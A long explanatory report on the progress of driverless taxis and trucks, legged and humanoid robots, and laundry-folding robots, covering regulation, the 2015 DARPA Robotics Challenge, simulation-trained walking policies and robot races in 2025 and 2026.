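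At the start of December 2026, Waymo customers could not take a freeway anywhere. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's November 11 ban and Waymo's own withdrawal elsewhere halted freeway rides in all five areas that had them, though the company still tests on freeways with employees at the wheel. The ban has no end date. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

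Waymo plans to open in London and Munich but had no public service abroad when it announced its September launches. Chinese companies expanded abroad earlier. WeRide, from Guangzhou, began carrying passengers in Abu Dhabi in late 2021 with a safety operator on board, and started a commercial service there without one in November 2025. Those four years are much longer than Waymo's recent intervals, but WeRide was still developing its driverless cars when it arrived, as Waymo was in Phoenix. Baidu already had a large driverless service in China when it signed an agreement with Dubai's transport authority in March 2025, and it received a permit for driverless tests there about ten months later. The time a company needs in a new city seems to depend more on how mature its system is on arrival than on whether the city is abroad.

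### Why trucks did not come first

Many autonomous trucking startups and research projects failed in the early 2020s, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), even though freight had looked like the easier business. Paxton says the task seems well defined because it mostly consists of driving down a highway on a known route. Drivers are also hard to recruit.

One problem is stopping. The distance a vehicle needs is

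stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

At 65 miles an hour (29 meters a second), with a computer that reacts in half a second, a car that brakes at 7 meters per second squared stops in about 75 meters. A loaded truck that brakes at only 4 meters per second squared needs about 120 meters, or about 226 meters if a wet road halves its braking. These figures are approximate, but a truck's sensors clearly have to recognize a stopped car or a lost tire from well over 200 meters away. A full truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 18 times as much as a car, and so hits with about 18 times the energy at the same speed.

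Self-driving trucks also can't start in low-risk conditions. Waymo could begin on quiet suburban streets, where most mistakes are survivable, but a long-haul truck has to travel at highway speed on its first useful trip. Customers also have little use for a truck that can drive only half the route.

Companies developing driverless trucks have also had far less experience to learn from. By the end of June 2026, trucks from Aurora, the leading American developer, had covered nearly 440,000 miles without a driver. Waymo's cars cover more than that in a day. Aurora's trucks have driven many more miles with people supervising, but those miles give less evidence of how a truck performs without a driver.

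In December 2021, a truck from TuSimple gave the first convincing demonstration of driverless trucking. It drove 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix at night with nobody on board, while a survey vehicle drove ahead and police followed. TuSimple gave up its American operations two years later. Two other self-driving truck companies also closed, Starsky Robotics in 2020 and Embark in 2023.

Waymo had been testing trucks since 2017. In July 2023 it put its freight business aside to concentrate on taxis, while continuing some technical work with the truck maker Daimler. Waymo had more driverless experience than any freight company, and its cars and trucks used the same basic system. If its skill with cars had carried over almost completely, continuing to develop trucks would have cost little. The decision suggests that trucks still needed an expensive development project of their own, as one would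 expect from method transfer.

### Driverless freight in late 2026

People also moved from self-driving cars to trucks. Chris Urmson, the DARPA veteran who later led Google's self-driving program, co-founded Aurora and runs it. In May 2025 Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks. Soon afterwards Paccar, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora said the observer only monitored the trip and could help after a breakdown (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). In July 2026 Aurora introduced trucks from another maker, International, that run with the front seats empty, although an employee sometimes rides in the back.

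A truck carrying an observer who never drives is still driverless, so regular driverless freight began in May 2025, about four and a half years after Waymo's public service in Phoenix. A stricter definition might put the start in July 2026. Trucks took about three and a half years to go from demonstration to service, which was short compared with cars.

Aurora expands one route at a time, and sometimes one direction at a time. When it opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso in 2025, it was still validating the return trip, according to Trucking Dive (2025). The route also required tests in dust storms. Aurora writes in its *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) that its combination of sensors sees through dense dust at twice the range of cameras, and that this work would also help on its planned route to Phoenix. Driving in rain and heavy wind required a software release in January 2026.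 Aurora also had to validate additional types of trailer.

By July 2026 Aurora had ten driverless routes across the southern United States. Its total had passed 100,000 driverless miles by late October 2025 and 250,000 in January 2026 (Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2026). Aurora took more than five months to add the next 190,000, so its monthly pace fell in the first half of 2026. A long-haul trucker drives roughly 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's total equals between four and five years of one person's driving.

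Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026) reports that Aurora expected to expand to 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030. Paxton adds that the carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 vehicles. However, finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that late hardware and component quality checks slowed assembly in the autumn, and Aurora hoped to reach its target production rate only in early December.

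To grow from 200 trucks to 30,000 in four years, Aurora would have to double its fleet every six or seven months. Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026, a rate that would double it about every 19 months. Fast growth is easier from Aurora's much smaller base, but Aurora would have to sustain its faster pace until its fleet was well past Waymo's present size.

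Its rivals are behind. Kodiak has delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with an observer on board, and said in the autumn of 2026 that it was months away from making deliveries with no one in the cab. Volvo and its partners started an autonomous freight service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

Aurora was therefore expanding on freeways in the same month that Waymo left them, as Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) points out. This doesn't show that the trucks handle construction better. Even if Aurora had had no such incident in its 440,000 miles, the reasoning that applies to fatal crashes would only show with 95% confidence that incidents happen less than once every 147,000 miles or so. Aurora does have the advantage of running on a few fixed routes, so it can follow planned closures much more easily than a taxi company that serves whole cities.

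### Mines, farms and sidewalks

Komatsu put driverless haul trucks to work at a copper mine in Chile in 2008, three years after Stanley won the desert race and twelve years before Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public. Komatsu had been testing such trucks since the 1990s, so they can't have originated with the race.

A loaded mining truck can weigh more than 400 tons, ten times as much as a full highway truck, so weight alone can't explain the delay in freight. Mine operators control who enters the site. The trucks follow mapped roads by satellite positioning, and other vehicles on the site carry devices that report where they are. If something unexpected happens, the trucks can stop without causing a pileup. Kodiak also started on private roads, on a smaller scale. Its first trucks with nobody on board carried sand in a Texas oil field, starting around the beginning of 2025.

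Automation has spread more slowly on farms, even though few bystanders are at risk there. Tractors that steer themselves by satellite have been common on large American farms for years, but usually with a farmer in the cab to watch the machinery and the ground. That work took much longer to automate than steering. In January 2022, John Deere presented a tractor that could till a field with nobody on board.

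Sidewalk delivery robots do operate among the public. Starship Technologies began a commercial service in the English town of Milton Keynes in 2018, with small six-wheeled robots that carry groceries at walking pace and can get help from remote staff. At 4 miles an hour, a robot can brake within about half a meter, and stopping is nearly always safe. It doesn't have to predict nearly as far ahead as a car does, and its mistakes are much less likely to kill anyone.

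### Permission and liability

Regulations written for human drivers can obstruct driverless trucks. One example is a rule on warning triangles, which a driverless truck has nobody to put out. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, other than for normal traffic, the driver has ten minutes to place three warning devices, one about 10 feet from the truck and one about 100 feet away in each direction. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) describes the rule and its history.

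Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. The agency published their request in March 2023 (FMCSA, 2023), a few months before Waymo left freight, and refused it in December 2024. In its decision, FMCSA noted that the companies wanted the permission to cover other firms too, and "any configuration of similar effectiveness". According to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*, the agency objected that the application gave too little detail about the devices and not enough data to show that they were as safe as triangles.

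Aurora sued, then dropped the case after it received a temporary waiver in October 2025. A five-year exemption for the whole industry took effect on October 7, 2026. The truckers' association OOIDA had objected that beacons might fail, or be useless on a truck lying on its side. The agency answered that triangles also fall over or never get placed, and that it had no data suggesting beacons fail more often. It no longer held the lack of good data against the companies, as it had in 2024.

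The wait was 31 months for the waiver and 43 for the exemption, but it probably delayed freight by less, because Aurora started its service five months before it had the waiver. The rule limited growth more than it delayed the first trip. A company with a handful of trucks can keep people on board or nearby to put out warning triangles, but doing that for hundreds of trucks would eliminate much of the saving.

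Regulators can also impose narrower restrictions. In 2023 California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars entirely. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, the state could ban Waymo from freeways and leave its street service running. The same rules let police cite a company for its car's traffic violations, which matters when there is no driver to ticket.

Carr's worry about who pays after a crash has proved manageable for taxis, where one company generally runs both the software and the fleet and is the obvious party to hold responsible. Freight divides these roles among a software developer, a truck maker, a firm that installs the sensors and a carrier, so each has reason to worry about the others' mistakes. Aurora said that the truck maker Paccar's request for an observer was not prompted by a safety or technical problem. The request still kept someone in the driver's seat for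 more than a year, and Aurora had to use another manufacturer's trucks to operate without an observer.

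## Legged robots: from the falls of 2015 to learned walking and running

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the robots that went inside could do little to help. DARPA responded the next year with the Robotics Challenge, a prize contest for robots that could work in such a place. Its earlier races had helped to start the driverless car industry, and now it wanted robots that could open doors, climb stairs and use tools made for people. Gill Pratt, who managed the program, also hoped to find out how fast such robots could improve, according to an *Economist* report excerpted in Afflictor's *Humanoid Robots Are Not Yet At The Ready-For-Take-Off Point*.

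### Eight tasks in an hour

The DARPA Robotics Challenge final took place in Pomona, California, on June 5 and 6, 2015. Each of the 23 teams had two one-hour runs. The robot had to drive a small utility vehicle around barriers, get out, open a door and go through it, turn a valve a full circle, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb four steps. The surprise task involved a large electrical switch on the first day, and on the second the robot had to move a plug from one socket to another (DARPA's official account, reprinted in Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, 2018).

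Operators worked out of sight of the course, and DARPA deliberately gave them a bad connection. While a robot was doing the four "indoor" tasks, the only continuous link ran at 9,600 bits per second. Camera images and other large files came through in one-second bursts, with blackouts of up to 30 seconds between them. The blackouts became shorter during the run and stopped after about 45 minutes. A robot that needed constant steering would therefore lose more time waiting than one that could carry on alone.

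Three teams completed all eight tasks. South Korea's KAIST finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, Florida's IHMC in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue in 55 minutes and 15 seconds. Four teams scored nothing. In DARPA's informal tests, a non-athlete completed the course in about two minutes.

Robots fell 26 times in the official runs, and only one, Tartan Rescue's CHIMP, got up again without human help. The 46 runs lasted at most an hour each, so robots fell at least once every 1.8 hours on average, even though most of them spent much of that time standing still. If falls came at random at that rate, a robot would have about a 1% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without falling.

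The robots in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge final had improved since the trials of December 2013, although Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) gave the harshest verdict on the event. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* notes that the 2013 robots had power cables and constant contact with their operators, and only four teams scored points for driving. In 2015 the robots carried their own power, and 18 teams attempted the drive. Part of the gain came from an easier course. DARPA originally planned to have the robots climb an industrial ladder and replace a cooling pump, but *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), a German team's account of its robot, reports that DARPA cut the number and difficulty of the tasks shortly before the final.

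The contest also did not show that legs were the right way to do the job. Of the top three robots, only IHMC's, an Atlas built by Boston Dynamics, relied on walking. KAIST's winning robot could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees, and CHIMP ran on tracks.

### Why no industry followed

In the 2005 race, cars covered 132 miles with nobody controlling them, so an investor who watched could see that the missing ability, driving without a human, worked at least in a desert. No robot at the 2015 final in Pomona worked fully on its own. Pratt told reporters beforehand that the machines were "mostly puppets with a little bit of smarts in them" (Thielman, 2015, *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge*). The final showed remote control with some useful automation, which is probably the main reason it started no rush.

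*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors. The programmed movements were also fragile. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practiced with, and another robot fell because its estimate of the ground's height was off by four centimeters. The hardware was also unreliable. Atkeson's team used an Atlas, and something on it broke every few hours or, at best, every few days.

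The robots also had no ready market. Pratt told Thielman that the prototypes cost from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars each, and that the price would fall once someone matched the technology to a market. Driverless cars had roads to run on and an obvious market from the start, since people already paid for trips. A robot for nuclear accidents has very few customers, and in a factory or warehouse a humanoid would have to compete with simpler machines.

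Another explanation is that the teams had too little time. The *Economist* report quotes an expert who thought robust walking took about five years to develop from scratch, and the Atlas teams had less than two. Atkeson and colleagues add that DARPA held three contests for cars and only one for humanoids, and they expected dramatic improvement if it held more. This is plausible, since driverless cars would have looked hopeless if DARPA had stopped after the 2004 contest. The earlier breakthrough in driving also took trained people away from humanoid robotics instead of supplying them. Atkeson and colleagues complained that companies working on automated driving were hiring every student who knew about machine perception.

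Walking remained unreliable for years. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports tests of the humanoid robot Valkyrie for bomb disposal, in which 19 of 33 timed runs succeeded and 10 ended in falls. In four of the falls, the robot caught its toe on a cinder block because each foot followed a preset path while the robot's estimate of its own position drifted.

### Pratt's forecast

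Pratt himself was optimistic. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, published in the summer of 2015, Pratt (2015) compared the state of robotics to the period about half a billion years ago when animal life diversified rapidly. Computing, data storage and communications had all been improving exponentially, and he expected two newer technologies to turn these gains into robot abilities: deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from millions of examples, and cloud robotics, in which every robot learns over a network from the experience of all the others. Adding robots would then add to the shared experience and so make the robots better.

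The example he gave Thielman was a household robot that finds an object it doesn't recognize. It checks with other robots over the internet, and if none of them can identify it, it asks a person. The person explains that the object is a jar of oil and belongs next to the vinegar, and that information is then available to every robot. He expected robots to learn in other ways too, including by trying things out in simulation, which he called learning from imagination.

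According to Afflictor, which reprints the paper's opening, Pratt thought robotics would speed up once someone had solved the "generalizable knowledge representation problem". Solving it means putting what one robot learns into a form that a different robot can use somewhere else. A jar's name and location are easy to share this way, but how to grip it is harder to share because the grip depends on the robot's fingers and motors and the friction of the glass.

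Pratt also answered an objection that he credited to Brooks, the roboticist who disputes that Waymo's taxis are driverless. Brooks observed that chess programs can beat any human but can't even play tic-tac-toe, so robots might likewise master one task after another without getting closer to mastering the rest. Pratt replied that chess programs have the rules of chess built in, whereas deep learning uses general techniques with little task-specific structure.

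At Pomona, DARPA gave every team a fast link to remote computers and storage, which was an early chance to try cloud robotics. No team used it, mostly for lack of time.

### How a robot learns to walk in a simulator

The method that did spread came from a group at ETH Zurich and its collaborators, who worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. In 2015, most engineers had programmed robots to walk with software that planned each footstep, then calculated the joint forces that would keep the robot balanced. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), by Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, instead used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network called a policy controls the robot by trial and error, and a training program adjusts the network to make higher-scoring actions more likely.

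A real robot would wear out long before it had made enough errors, so the training took place in a physics simulator. But simulators are wrong in many small ways. Atkeson and colleagues had listed some after Pomona, including friction that varies with dirt and leaking oil, delays in the electronics, and parts that bend. They doubted that more testing in simulation would have helped their robot much.

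Hwangbo and colleagues dealt with the errors in two ways. The joints were the hardest part to simulate, because a motor, gears, a spring and several layers of software lie between a command and the resulting force. The team had the real robot move its legs for a few minutes, recorded over a million measurements, and trained a small separate network to predict each joint's force from its recent movements. This network replaced the motors in the simulator. To handle the remaining errors, the team made 30 versions of the simulated robot with different masses, centers of gravity and joint positions, so that the policy could not depend on any exact value.

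The policy received the commanded speed and direction, the tilt and motion of the body, and the recent positions of the joints. It returned a target angle for each of the 12 joints, many times a second. The score rewarded it for following the command and took off points for wasted effort, slipping feet and jerky movement. The team increased these penalties gradually, because a robot that faces them in full from the start tends to learn to stand still. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximizes

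average over simulated robots of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where *r* is the score at each time step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later scores less weight. The average over many robots makes the policy robust. A gait that works brilliantly on one version and falls over on the others gets a poor result.

Training the robot to walk took about four hours on a desktop computer. The team then copied the policy to the real ANYmal without further training. The robot ran at 1.5 meters per second, 25% above its previous record. A second policy got it back on its feet every time the researchers laid it down in an awkward position, which almost no robot in Pomona could do. Policies trained without the learned motor model failed on the real robot, so random variation alone would not have been enough.

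### The teacher and the student

That robot walked on flat floors. Rough ground is harder to learn, because a robot without cameras can't see the ground under its feet, and the same sensor readings can require different actions. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues solved this in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) by training two policies, one after the other.

The first is the teacher. The simulator gives it information that no real robot has: the exact shape of the ground around each foot, how slippery it is, which feet are touching it, and any outside force pushing on the body. With all this it learns by reinforcement fairly easily. The second policy, the student, receives only what ANYmal's own joint and motion sensors would measure, but it gets a record of about the last two seconds. It learns by copying. While the student walks in the simulator, the training program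 compares its output with what the teacher would have done and reduces

(teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's summary − student's summary)².

The teacher's network condenses the hidden information about the terrain into a summary, which is a short list of numbers. To match it, the student has to infer the terrain from its recent movements. For instance, if a foot stops earlier than expected, it has probably hit a step. The team also adjusted the simulated ground during training, favoring slopes and steps that the robot crossed on some attempts but not all, because the robot learns little from ground that is trivial or impossible to cross.

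The simulator contained only hard surfaces shaped into hills, steps and stairs, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water zero-shot, with no training on any of them. When a foot caught on an obstacle, the robot lifted the foot higher and tried again. Nobody had programmed the robot to do this, and Valkyrie had fallen four times because it lacked this reflex. In February 2020, two ANYmals used the policy on hour-long missions in an underground DARPA contest, and the policy never failed.

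The idea of a privileged teacher came from driving research. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained a simulated car that was given the position of every other vehicle, then trained a second to copy the first using only camera images. Vladlen Koltun co-wrote both the driving paper and the legged-robot paper. The method moved from cars to legged robots within about a year, without the involvement of a driverless car company or the use of driving data.

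### From four legs to two

Other groups soon extended the recipe. The dates in the table are those on which the researchers first published their results.

| Date | Robot and achievement | Reused | New or retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | ANYmal walks on flat ground and gets up after falls | Standard learning algorithm | Motor model, simulated robot, policies |
| October 2020 | ANYmal crosses mud, snow and rubble without cameras | Robot, learned motor model, simulation | Teacher, student, simulated terrain |
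| May 2021 | Two-legged Cassie climbs stairs without cameras | Randomized simulation | Policy, scoring, simulated stairs |
| January 2022 | ANYmal hikes a mountain trail with a view of the ground | Teacher and student | Student that weighs sight against touch |
| March 2023 | Digit, a full-size humanoid, walks outdoors | Teacher and student, fast simulator | Policies for the new body |
| September 2023 | Small four-legged robots do parkour | Fast simulator, robots on general sale | Obstacle courses, student with a depth camera |
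| June 2024 | Unitree's H1 humanoid does parkour | Parkour training method | Policy, scoring, simulated body |

Sight mattered because a blind robot has to touch an obstacle before it can react, and it can't touch a gap. In *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022), an ANYmal that could see the ground reached a Swiss summit in 31 minutes, slightly less than the time signposted for hikers. The robots in *Robot Parkour Learning* (Zhuang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) climbed boxes about one and a half times their own height. Nine months later, Ziwen Zhuang was also first author of *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (Zhuang, Yao and Zhao, 2024), in which the H1 jumped onto 42-centimeter-high platforms and across 80-centimeter gaps.

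The move from flat to rough ground took 21 months, and the move from there to parkour took almost three years. Parkour then spread from four-legged robots to humanoids in only nine months. Humanoids are harder to balance, with a higher center of gravity and only two feet, but by 2024 a group that wanted to try a new body could get most of what it needed ready-made.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues ran thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics chip. Training on flat ground took under four minutes, about a sixtieth of the time it had taken in 2019, and training on rough ground took about twenty. Faster training lets researchers try far more ideas. The team released their code, and many later projects started from it.

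Motors also became cheaper and better suited to the method. Many newer robots use strong electric motors with little gearing. Joints built this way have low friction, which makes them easier to simulate, and a hard landing turns the motor instead of breaking the gears. Unitree, a Chinese company, sold four-legged robots of this kind for a few thousand dollars and in 2024 introduced a small humanoid, the G1, at $16,000. Prices fell before anyone had found a large practical use for humanoids, though Pratt had expected a market to bring them down. Many of the early buyers were laboratories.

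Lighter robots also made falls less damaging. Atkeson and colleagues skipped practicing most of the tasks at the Pomona rehearsal because they thought a fall without a safety rope would wreck their Atlas. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) describes a robot built for learned control that fell 38 times on concrete and other surfaces. The only damage came from loose screws and glue, and the researchers could usually restart it within five seconds.

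Engineers rarely reused the skill itself. They normally trained a new policy from scratch for each new body, with new scoring rules and often new terrain. The spread of learned walking was therefore method transfer and input transfer. It was fast because retraining had become so easy that it hardly mattered whether the old skill carried over. The method suits walking because the simulation mostly has to model the robot's own body and firm ground. It works less well for hands, which must deal with objects that bend and slip.

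### Pratt's forecast after ten years

Pratt was right that deep learning would transform robots' abilities, and of his ideas, learning from imagination mattered most for walking. Sharing happened where he had not expected it, among thousands of simulated robots that pooled their experience inside one computer and among engineers who shared code. Real robots contributed very little. The ANYmal of 2019, for example, supplied a few minutes of data about its motors.

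Waymo's taxis, which share software, fit Pratt's picture better than any legged robot does, but they all do the same job with much the same sensors. A walking policy likewise works on another copy of the same robot, but usually not on a different model. Pratt's condition was that this problem be solved, but for walking, engineers worked around it instead.

Pratt and Brooks both seem to have been partly right. The learning algorithm is as general as Pratt said, since much the same code trains a dog-sized robot and a humanoid. But each trained policy is as narrow as a chess program, so one that can run 1,500 meters can't open a door.

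Pratt's forecast is hard to refute because he gave no date. Discover's *What a Robot Cambrian Explosion Means* quotes him as writing that the timing of tipping points is difficult to predict. Anyone who took the forecast to mean that useful robots would spread rapidly within ten years would have been disappointed. Pratt now runs the Toyota Research Institute. In a recent interview, which the institute summarizes in *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, he points to better AI but also to missing reasoning, limited data and cycles of hype.

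### The races of 2025 and 2026

Running shows how fast one ability can improve once the method and hardware exist. Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025 and the first World Humanoid Robot Games that August, and held both again in 2026.

| Distance | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 meters | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
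| 1,500 meters | 6:34.40 | 2:21.6 | 3:26.00 |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 |

The 2026 track times come from Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*, and the half-marathon time and the human record for that distance come from Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). For the 2025 sprint, Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) gives 21.50 seconds, which matches the result from the 2025 Games, but its *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives "over 12 seconds".

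Average speeds rose by a factor of 2.3 to 3.2 in about a year. The 2025 half-marathon winner, Tiangong Ultra, followed a human runner who carried a signaling device. The 2026 winner, built by the phone maker Honor, navigated by itself. It covered 21 kilometers in exactly the time IHMC's robot had taken to complete the eight tasks in Pomona.

It is hard to tell from these times how much of the gain came from learning. Stronger motors, better cooling and longer legs also make a robot faster, and teams built some of these robots for racing. A track is also flat, dry and empty, so it lacks most of what makes walking hard elsewhere. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that roboticists call sprinting the easy part of the problem.

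Stopping was harder than running. ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026) describes a robot that ran the 100 meters in 8.86 seconds on August 25, then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. At its average speed of 11.3 meters per second, a robot braking at 5 meters per second squared would need about 13 meters to stop. Dennis Hong of UCLA, one of the leaders of a team that scored three points in Pomona, told reporters that the run was a significant milestone, but he thought the fall raised more meaningful questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, recover from mistakes and carry on working.

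### The 2015 course today

DARPA never reran the course, so newer robots can only be compared with those of 2015 task by task. The best evidence comes from IHMC, which finished second. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) compares the team's 2015 Atlas, which did eight tasks in an hour under close remote control, with its current humanoid, Alex. Alex goes through doors and sorts objects between several stations automatically, in tens of seconds, and its operator can leave it alone for much of the time.

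| Task in 2015 | Can a humanoid do it unaided in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Drive a vehicle | Little evidence; driverless cars have removed most of the reason to try |
| Get out of the vehicle | Little evidence |
| Open a door and go through | Yes, in tests |
| Turn a valve | Probably, if engineers have prepared the robot for that type of valve |
| Cut a hole in a wall | Doubtful |
| Throw a switch or move a plug | The switch probably; the plug is harder because of its cable |
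| Cross rubble | Yes, if the rubble is fairly stable |
| Climb stairs | Yes |

The entries for the two walking tasks and the door are the most certain. Walking improved much more than the use of hands, and five of the eight tasks depended mainly on hands. Gao Yang of the Chinese company Spirit AI says in AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026) that unscrewing a bottle cap is still difficult for robots and that simulators handle flexible objects such as cables poorly.

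Humanoids are not yet in wide use, but some have found regular work in an easier job than disaster response. Digit began paid work in a warehouse in Georgia in mid-2024, nine years after the Pomona final, and *We Are Not There Yet* (Guo, 2025) describes it handling empty containers for Amazon. Four-legged robots were several years ahead. Boston Dynamics put its Spot on general sale in 2020, and from 2021 a charging dock let it patrol industrial sites without a handler. Spot's walking software relied mainly on explicit calculation at the time, so the first services didn't require learned walking.

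A robot would also need to do each task reliably, not just once. Spirit AI reports that its wheeled robots succeed at 90% of simple tasks in a tidy living room. A robot with that success rate on each of the eight tasks in Pomona would complete the whole course in 43% of its runs, if failures were independent. To complete the course in 90% of its runs, it would need to succeed at each task 98.7% of the time, which means failing about one-eighth as often.

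## Robot hands: picking goods and folding laundry

Robots could walk over rubble years before they could reliably unscrew a bottle cap. Two everyday jobs, folding laundry and picking single products off warehouse shelves, show how robot hands progressed from their first successes to paid work. A robot first folded laundry convincingly in 2010, and shelf picking was the subject of a public contest from 2015 to 2017. Most of the robots used for these jobs have simple grippers instead of hands with fingers.

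### Towels, from 2010 to 2022

The hard part of getting a robot to fold towels was having it take one from a heap and work out its shape, as Ness (2010) explains in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*. Computer vision had developed mainly for rigid objects, and a crumpled towel has no fixed shape to recognize. Once a towel lies in a known position, a robot can fold it with standard factory techniques.

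Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and two undergraduates at Berkeley solved this on the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot lifted a towel and turned it slowly in front of a pair of cameras, first with one arm and then with the other, until it found two adjacent corners. The software used only geometric cues, so the towel's color and material made little difference. The robot then folded the towel on a table, smoothing it after each fold, and put it on a stack. It succeeded in all 50 trials with towels it had never seen.

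Fifty successes in a row give 95% confidence only that the true success rate was above about 94%. WGBH's *robots are really bad at folding towels* (2015) reports that the robot took 20 minutes per towel at first and later a minute and a half. It could still fail on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out onesie.

Robots took longer to become fast at folding clothes. Early systems often needed 10 to 20 minutes per garment, according to *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022). The robot in that paper folded a crumpled T-shirt in under two minutes on average and succeeded 93% of the time. A neural network used images from an overhead camera to choose each action and where the two grippers should take hold. The most useful action was a fling, in which the robot stretched the shirt between its grippers and swung it forward and back, much as a person shakes out a sheet. Once the network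 classified the shirt as smooth enough, the robot folded it along lines that a user had drawn.

People marked good grasp points to start the training, and then the robot practiced on its own. It dropped the shirt to crumple it, tried an action and scored the result by roughly

score = α × (increase in area covered) + β × (increase in estimated smoothness),

where α and β set the weight of each part. The whole system learned from 4,300 actions on real cloth. Folding had become about ten times as fast since the first towels of 2010, but there is no sign that it had become more reliable, although T-shirts are harder than towels.

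### Paid work in laundries

In 2024 the San Francisco startup Physical Intelligence introduced π0, which could fold clothes and clear tables, according to *Household Help*. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Much of its training data came from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records every movement. Engineers no longer had to write a separate program for finding the corners of clothes.

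Folding robots soon entered regular service. In April 2025 Dyna Robotics announced that its two-armed DYNA-1 had folded more than 800 napkins in 24 hours without help. The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours* gives a success rate of 99.4% and a speed of 60% of a person's. These figures imply that a person folds only about 56 napkins an hour, so the fold must have been elaborate or the quality standard strict. heise online reports that hotels and laundries use Dyna's robots for up to 16 hours a day. According to AIgazine, one robot at a laundromat in Sacramento folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, or about 2,200 a day.

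The best documented case of 2026 is a robot from the French startup Gobano. It folded towels for an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, with a success rate of 99.5% and 68% of a worker's output, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*. If a towel is too difficult, the robot puts it back on the heap and tries again later. The laundry belongs to the Henri Wartner Group, which installed the robot in the summer of 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*.

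| Year | Robot | Task | Time per item | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Berkeley's PR2 | Towels from a heap | 20 minutes | 50 of 50 |
| 2022 | SpeedFolding | Crumpled T-shirts | Under 2 minutes | 93% |
| 2025 | DYNA-1 | Napkins | Under 2 minutes | 99.4% |
| 2026 | Gobano | Towels from a heap | About 1.5 times a worker's | 99.5% |

The failure rate fell twelvefold in under three years, from 7% in 2022 to 0.6% in 2025, though napkins are much easier to fold than T-shirts. The small difference between the 2025 and 2026 results probably understates the progress, because Gobano's robot worked in a real laundry. By these records, the first convincing demonstration came in 2010 and regular service began 15 years later, in 2025.

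These robots also compete with older machines. Industrial laundries already had automatic folding machines, which people loaded by hand until recently. IFR's *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023) describes a specialized robot, VELUM, that has loaded them at a Bavarian laundry since November 2022. It handles 500 to 600 textiles an hour, at least fifteen times DYNA-1's rate with napkins. The main advantage of a general two-armed robot is that it can do jobs for which nobody has built a special machine, or work in laundries too small to buy one.

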